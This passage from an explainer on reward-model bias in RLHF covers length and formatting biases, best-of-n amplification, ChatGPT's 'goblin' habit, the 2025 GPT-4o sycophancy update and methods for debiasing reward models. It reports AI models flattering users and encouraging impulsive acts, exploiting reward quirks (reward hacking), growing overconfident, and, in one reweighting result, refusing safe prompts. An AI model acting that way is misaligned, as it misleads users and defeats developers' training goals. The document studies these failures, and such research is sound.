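where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. If a list adds 0.1 points and answers with and without lists are otherwise alike, training multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.1k). A policy that starts with lists in 20% of its answers would use them in 40% with k = 10 and in 83% with k = 30.

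For best-of-n without tied scores, the share of responses that show a given behaviour changes by

n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

Here g is 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than that response. The covariance is positive if the behaviour is more common among responses with a large U^(n−1). A response that outscores 90% of the others has a U^(n−1) of 0.9 when n is 2, but only about 0.21 when n is 16. When n is large, the outcome therefore depends on the highest scores. Sycophantic answers could score lower than accurate ones on average and still become more common if a few of them scored extremely high.

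### How much of the early gains came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer answers. They trained small language models on three preference datasets: WebGPT, in which people judged answers to general questions; Stack, which used upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, a set of conversations with automatically generated preferences. They then sorted answers from before and after training into groups of similar length and compared scores within each group.

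| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The Stack model's answers were already close to the length limit, so it had less to gain by writing more.

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models learned to favour them much more strongly. Across sets of eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. The reward models gave similar scores to both answers in most of their training pairs. Where the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most of the pairs the models ranked wrongly. Simplicity bias would predict this pattern.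 Training the policy against these reward models then increased the length of its answers further.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary RLHF. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

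Even if the judges favoured long answers, that does not fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than training on length did (141 tokens against 118), but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to be more descriptive to write longer answers. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful.

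Changes to the reinforcement-learning step often limited the growth in length, but the answers were still longer than the starting model's. The researchers concluded that the reward models were the main source of the problem.

### Format biases from a small amount of data

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little biased data can make a reward model prefer a format. They removed every example with lists from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same answer without it. With no added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, it did so 77.5% of the time. The same proportion of pairs with bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

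These pairs were unusually effective for training because the list was the only difference that could explain the label, and the researchers had removed any other examples that might have contradicted it. In ordinary data, a response with a list also differs from the alternative in other ways that could explain the label, so the same number of biased choices would probably have less effect.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether policies would exploit these preferences, using a reward model trained on somewhat more biased data (0.7% for bold and 1.4% for lists). As n grew in best-of-n selection, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares rose somewhat even with a reward model trained without the added pairs.

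The researchers then trained a policy that rarely used bold text. Offline DPO used preference pairs made from the starting policy's answers. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds and collected new answers from the latest policy in each round. The researchers also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
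| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Iterative DPO, which trains on fresh answers, produced about as much bias after one round with 20,000 prompts as offline DPO did with 60,000. This is likely because a rare format seldom appears in data from the starting policy. If 0.4% of answers use bold, only about 2% of sets of five answers contain an example to reward. Once 10% of answers use it, about 41% of sets do, so each round increases the number of examples that can be rewarded in the next.

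The win rates suggest that the policies also improved, but the judge may have favoured bold text. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length but not for bold text, and its judge is a version of GPT-4. In a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured bold text. Scores on a set of school mathematics problems changed much less, rising from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO and falling to 73.6% with PPO.

### Later evidence on amplification

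Shapira and colleagues tested their theory with questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of prompts. As the theory predicted, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

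Training against the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested could instead favour answers that are too short, because those models often gave padded answers lower scores. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2026 research on reasoning models in which a length penalty that always applied led to reward hacking and a collapse in the models' reasoning.

### The goblin habit in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a minor preference in a reward spread through several generations of a commercial system. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked that the investigation include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports one example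 in which the chatbot called ovens "filthy little goblins".

The increase was larger in GPT-5.4 and was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. It was instructed to use playful language, which explains part of the difference.

OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to responses with "goblin" or "gremlin". This comparison does not isolate the effect of the words, because a response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. Comparing pairs of responses that differ only in the creature word would show whether the word itself raised the score.

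The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes the spread to a five-step loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive verbal habit.
3. The habit becomes more common in the responses the model writes during training.
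4. Developers use some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the habit.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which supports the fourth step. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. But OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without the reward or without the reused responses, so its account does not show how much each contributed.

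OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 despite never having the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore told the model to avoid them in Codex, its coding tool, through an added instruction that suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. The instruction, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), allows exceptions only when a creature is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

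The text of OpenAI's account gives no absolute rates, so a 175% increase could mean going from 4 mentions per million responses to 11, or from 4 per hundred to 11. The account also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures, or whether the reward came from human judgements, an AI judge or something else. The preference could therefore have come from the labels, the base model or the description of the personality.

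### Goblins and superstition

The reward really did favour the goblin habit, even though the habit looks like a superstition. Skinner's pigeon would have lost nothing if it had stopped turning, whereas a model that stopped mentioning goblins would have scored lower on many of the Nerdy tasks. Because the mistake was in the evaluator, better credit assignment could have made the model's habit stronger, though it would have freed the pigeon from its habit.

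The fourth step of the loop is closer to superstition. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a whole response, including parts that had nothing to do with why developers kept it. If they keep an answer because it is correct, and the answer also happens to mention a goblin, the model learns to imitate the mention of the goblin too.

None of this requires the model to know what the reward favours. It therefore differs from reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards.

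### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

A more serious case had occurred a year earlier. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

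The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report experiments that tested each change separately.

A small change in the weights given to different rewards can reverse the effect of training. Suppose the main reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 3. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and feedback 0.2, flattery lowers the total by 0.2 points. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, flattery raises the total by 0.2, and further training makes the model more flattering.

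OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. This was a weak check on a reward based partly on users' approval, because the trial and the reward could both favour the same flattering answers. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

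Ratings from users may be especially prone to this bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that shares it. They did not test this conjecture, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings do come from users judging answers to their own prompts.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, points out that the later report contains no commitment to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

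## Methods for removing biases from reward models

OpenAI addressed the goblin habit only after it had spread. Other methods correct the reward model before a policy trains against it, by changing its training data, its training objective, its internal state or the weight of each training pair.

### Rewriting the data

Training on pairs of answers in which length and content vary separately can teach a reward model to ignore length. Ordinary preference data contain few such pairs, so in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) use GPT-4o-mini to create more. When a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the answers at different lengths while keeping their meaning. If the preference flips in more than half of the new comparisons, the researchers conclude that length decided the original choice. They then train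 the model to prefer B to a version of A cut to B's length. They also damage the content of some answers without changing their length, and train the model to prefer the undamaged versions.

About 47% of the 49,861 pairs tested showed length bias by this rule. After retraining, a small reward model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Guessing would score 50%, so the model no longer favoured longer answers on these pairs, but it chose the better answer only about as often as chance. A policy trained against it still improved. Its answers were 45% shorter on average, and its length-adjusted win rate against a Llama 2 model rose from 19.0% to 37.2%.

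The method assumes that any preference between two equally long answers reflects their content. But that preference comes from a reward model, so if the model also gives higher scores to answers with an agreeable tone, the new labels will preserve that bias.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from what should matter. For each prompt, a language model lists the qualities a good answer needs, such as accuracy. It then improves or damages one quality at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach the reward model what to ignore, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question. In one example, two answers about a seventeenth-century play appear under a question about computer connections. Neither is any use, so the model should score them equally. If their scores differ by Δ, the loss is

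−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when Δ is 0, and rises to 1.13 when Δ is 2. The pairs work like the ties that Moya and colleagues proposed, but nobody has to find two equally good answers.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. Where the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 83.2%. The researchers had not told the model to ignore length, but the language model sometimes listed conciseness as a quality, which introduced length indirectly. On RewardBench 2, however, accuracy fell by about two points in both mathematics and following precise instructions.

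This approach assumes that the language model's lists are right. The trained reward model outscored the language model that wrote its data by 2.9 points on RewardBench, so it had not simply copied that model's verdicts, but it could still absorb a mistaken idea of quality. A reward model could also learn from the pairs with unrelated questions to score all irrelevant answers alike, yet still favour list formatting in relevant ones. Adding these pairs improved accuracy beyond what the rewritten answers achieved alone, which suggests that at least part of what the model learns from them also applies to relevant answers.

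### Penalising dependence on a feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty to the training loss and leave the preference pairs unchanged. They sort answers into groups by an unwanted feature, such as length, and penalise the model when the distribution of its scores differs between groups.

One experiment put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and before the rejected answer in the other 20%. With an ordinary reward model, the trained policy used the phrase on 92.7% of test prompts. A penalty that compared all answers with the phrase to all answers without it reduced this to 62.6%. Making the same comparison separately within the preferred answers and within the rejected answers reduced it to 19.8%.

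Comparing all the answers at once can penalize a sound reward model. Suppose a model gives every preferred answer 1 point and every rejected answer 0, whether or not the answer contains the phrase. In the planted data, answers with the phrase would average 0.8 and answers without it 0.2. To make the averages equal, the model would have to deduct 0.6 points for the phrase. The separate comparison avoids this problem because the model already gives all preferred answers the same score.

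Neither version is always better. The researchers also trained models to classify film reviews, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as music. On test reviews that mentioned the concept, average accuracy was 73.9% with an ordinary reward model, 57.6% with the separate comparison and 88.0% with the overall comparison.

Someone must also name and measure the feature in advance. Even then, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, equal distributions do not guarantee invariance.

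### Editing neurons

Shinoda and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. They use 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. When the model scores an answer, they fix each of these neurons at its median value, so its activity no longer varies between answers. Fein and colleagues instead remove a single direction from the model's final internal state.

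The edit affected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX. It reversed FsfairX's preference for the invented "autumn hormone", but its effects on benchmarks were small. When the better answer was plainer, GRM's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while FsfairX's fell slightly. However, the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 model trained on the edited GRM's choices rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, although its answers were no shorter.

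The method assumes that the selected neurons encode little besides the bias. If a neuron that correlates with length actually tracks how many points an answer covers, fixing it would discard useful information.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, change how much each training pair counts. They train a reward model and then sample many nearby versions of its weights. If the versions that do better on a training pair also tend to do better on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer is plainer in style, then giving that pair more weight should improve a retrained model on the hard part. They call the size of this expected effect a susceptibility and estimate it from the covariance, across the sampled versions, between the loss on the pair and the loss on the hard part.

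In one study, researchers set a target of higher accuracy on the hard part and lower accuracy on the easy part, where the better answer is more stylish. They then calculated a weight for each pair and retrained the model.

| Test | Original model | Reweighted model |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, better answer plainer | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench, better answer more stylish | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
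| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The model relied less on style but did not become better at judging answers overall. Its accuracy also collapsed on safety prompts that a model should answer instead of refusing. Each weight belongs to one training pair, so the researchers could trace most of this loss to a small class of pairs. The weights also reduced bias in smaller and larger models of the same family without being recalculated.

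The method requires a benchmark that exposes the bias, though nobody has to describe the bias in words. RM-Bench was used here both to set the target and to measure most of the improvement, so the 14-point gain is weaker evidence than a similar gain on an unrelated test would be.

### When length carries information

A simpler correction estimates how a model's scores rise with length and subtracts that trend. Shinoda and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench for comparison. It nearly removed GRM's reliance on style, giving 69.5% accuracy when the better answer was more stylish and 67.0% when it was plainer. It overcorrected FsfairX, which then favoured plain answers, with accuracies of 59.6% and 80.1% in the same two cases.

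Subtracting the trend can even damage a perfect reward model. Suppose an answer's length is the sum of its useful coverage, c, and its padding, p, which vary independently and by the same amount. A perfect model scores only c, but its scores still rise with length, by half a point per unit. Subtracting that trend leaves

c − ½(c + p) = ½c − ½p

The corrected model gives coverage half as much credit as before and penalises padding as strongly as it rewards coverage. If coverage and padding follow bell-shaped distributions, the model picks the answer with better coverage only 75% of the time, instead of always. The correction removed the whole relationship between score and length as a bias, when all of it came from coverage.

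The same trade-off can also appear in the policy trained with the reward model. When Shinoda and colleagues used a fixed length penalty with GRM, the length-adjusted win rate of the trained Llama 3 model rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, but its ordinary win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. These results don't settle whether the shorter answers were better, because the two win rates moved in opposite directions and both came from a language model judge that may have its own length bias.

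### Moving a bias instead of removing it

Lamparth and colleagues make the broader objection that removing one bias from a reward model does not reduce the pressure on the policy to raise its score, so the policy may exploit another bias instead. Testing the reward model might not reveal this, because developers usually test it on a fixed set of answers, while training leads the policy to write different ones.

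Suppose, as a simplified case, that a reward model gives 1 point for each unit of length and 1 point for each unit of expressed confidence. Both features are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in the starting policy's answers. With a fixed penalty for moving away from that policy, ideal training shifts each feature by its own weight plus the other feature's weight times their correlation. If a developer then removes the length bonus, the effect on confidence depends on the correlation between the two features in the starting policy's answers.

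| Correlation of length and confidence | Rise in confidence with the length bonus | Rise in confidence without it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Length and confidence are plausibly negatively correlated, because hedging makes an answer longer and less confident. The length bonus had indirectly rewarded hedging, so removing it doubles the rise in confidence even though the reward for confidence has not changed.

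To look for this effect in a real model, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a recent Skywork reward model, deducting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. The chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 would mean no relation.

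Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels in training without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

The experiment shows less clearly that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, because confidence rose only slightly while accuracy fell a lot. The penalty may also have lowered accuracy directly, by leaving the model less room to work towards the right answer. Asking the untrained model for equally short answers would help separate the two explanations. The penalties were fixed in advance instead of matched to the size of the reward model's length bias, so the stronger one may have been too large.

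Shinoda and colleagues' results contain a milder example. With GRM as the reward model, the length penalty shortened the trained Gemma model's answers by 22% but raised the average number of exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66. With FsfairX, it shortened the answers without adding exclamation marks.

### Why testing the reward model is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality or any irrelevant feature other than the targeted one changed.

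| True quality | No other irrelevant feature shifts | Another irrelevant feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Their impossibility theorem states that no score calculated only from a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the test answers, the reward model and the correction the same, and constructs four starting policies that each lead to a different outcome. Any score based on the test answers is therefore the same in all four cases. The table for length and confidence works similarly, because the correlation there is a property of the starting policy and a fixed test set may not reveal it.

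The theorem assumes that training reaches the ideal policy for a given reward and a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model. The four cases also use simple linear scores and bell-shaped features. They show that a test set can be misleading, but not how often this happens with real models.

The researchers tested a version of the trend-subtracting correction on five real reward models. Across a set of general prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now scored shorter answers higher, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. When the corrected models selected answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for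 one of the five.

The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, counting the researchers' own retests. Another 12 reported that the trained policy improved, but not whether enough other irrelevant features had stayed the same. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's true quality. None of the 30 therefore reported the evidence needed to certify success, and none measured the trained policy's confidence. Many of the results are still compatible with success.

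### The proposed test and its cost

Lamparth and colleagues propose that developers certify a correction by optimising a policy against both the original and the corrected reward model, then comparing the quality of the answers and the shifts in at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should repeat this with at least two starting models from different families, and report whether the correction changed the overall scale of the scores. The scale matters because doubling every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

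A second theorem shows that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. This is less surprising than the first theorem, because these measurements define the outcomes.

Training each of two starting models with each of two reward models takes at least four runs, or 16 if each is repeated four times. Best-of-n selection takes less compute, but it may not reveal everything that training would. Developers also need a trustworthy measure of true quality, which is harder to get and which they often lack for tone or helpfulness. Even a perfect result applies only to the features they tracked.

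### What defenders of single corrections can reply

The impossibility theorem depends on changing the starting policy while the test answers stay the same. A developer usually knows which policy will be trained, so they could test the reward model on that policy's own answers. In principle, weighting each answer by e^(k × score), as in the formula for the ideal trained policy, would then predict how training will shift every measured feature. The prediction becomes unreliable when training is strong. With k = 10, an answer that scores one point higher counts about 22,000 times as much, so a few answers would determine the result.

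Defenders can also object to the demand that nothing else shifts. Shorter answers naturally contain fewer exclamation marks, and a small rise in confidence might be acceptable if the answers become much better. Lamparth and colleagues set tolerances that allow small shifts, and they distinguish contaminated success from harmful substitution. But someone still has to decide how much overconfidence to accept in exchange for a shorter answer.

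Correcting a single bias can also help in practice. In the retests, Fein and colleagues' method of removing a direction still improved results for four of five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues argue that if developers correct biases one after another as they appear, without the policy tests, each round may pass on a new bias to the next. Correcting several biases together has the same weakness if the developer checks only the reward model.

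Methods that teach a reward model what matters might leave fewer other biases for a policy to exploit. Srivastava and colleagues found that a policy trained with their reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, while its answers were only slightly shorter. Measuring that policy's confidence and sycophancy would help test this idea.

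### Where the contrasts come from

All these corrections need someone to name a bias or supply a contrast that exposes it. Even when a language model lists the qualities of a good answer, a developer has to ask for the list and decide to trust it. An animal often finds contrasts by acting. A rat that presses a lever only some of the time can discover whether food depends on pressing, and extinction weakens a dog's response to a metronome without anyone identifying the metronome as the problem. But an animal's habits can also keep it from finding the contrast, as happened with Skinner's pigeons.

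Like an animal, a policy in RLHF acts, and training can lead it to write answers that no annotator has seen, such as short, confident and wrong ones. But the reward model has usually finished learning by then. Training it further on new labels for the policy's answers would give it examples of confident answers that are wrong, provided the annotators do not also mistake confidence for accuracy.
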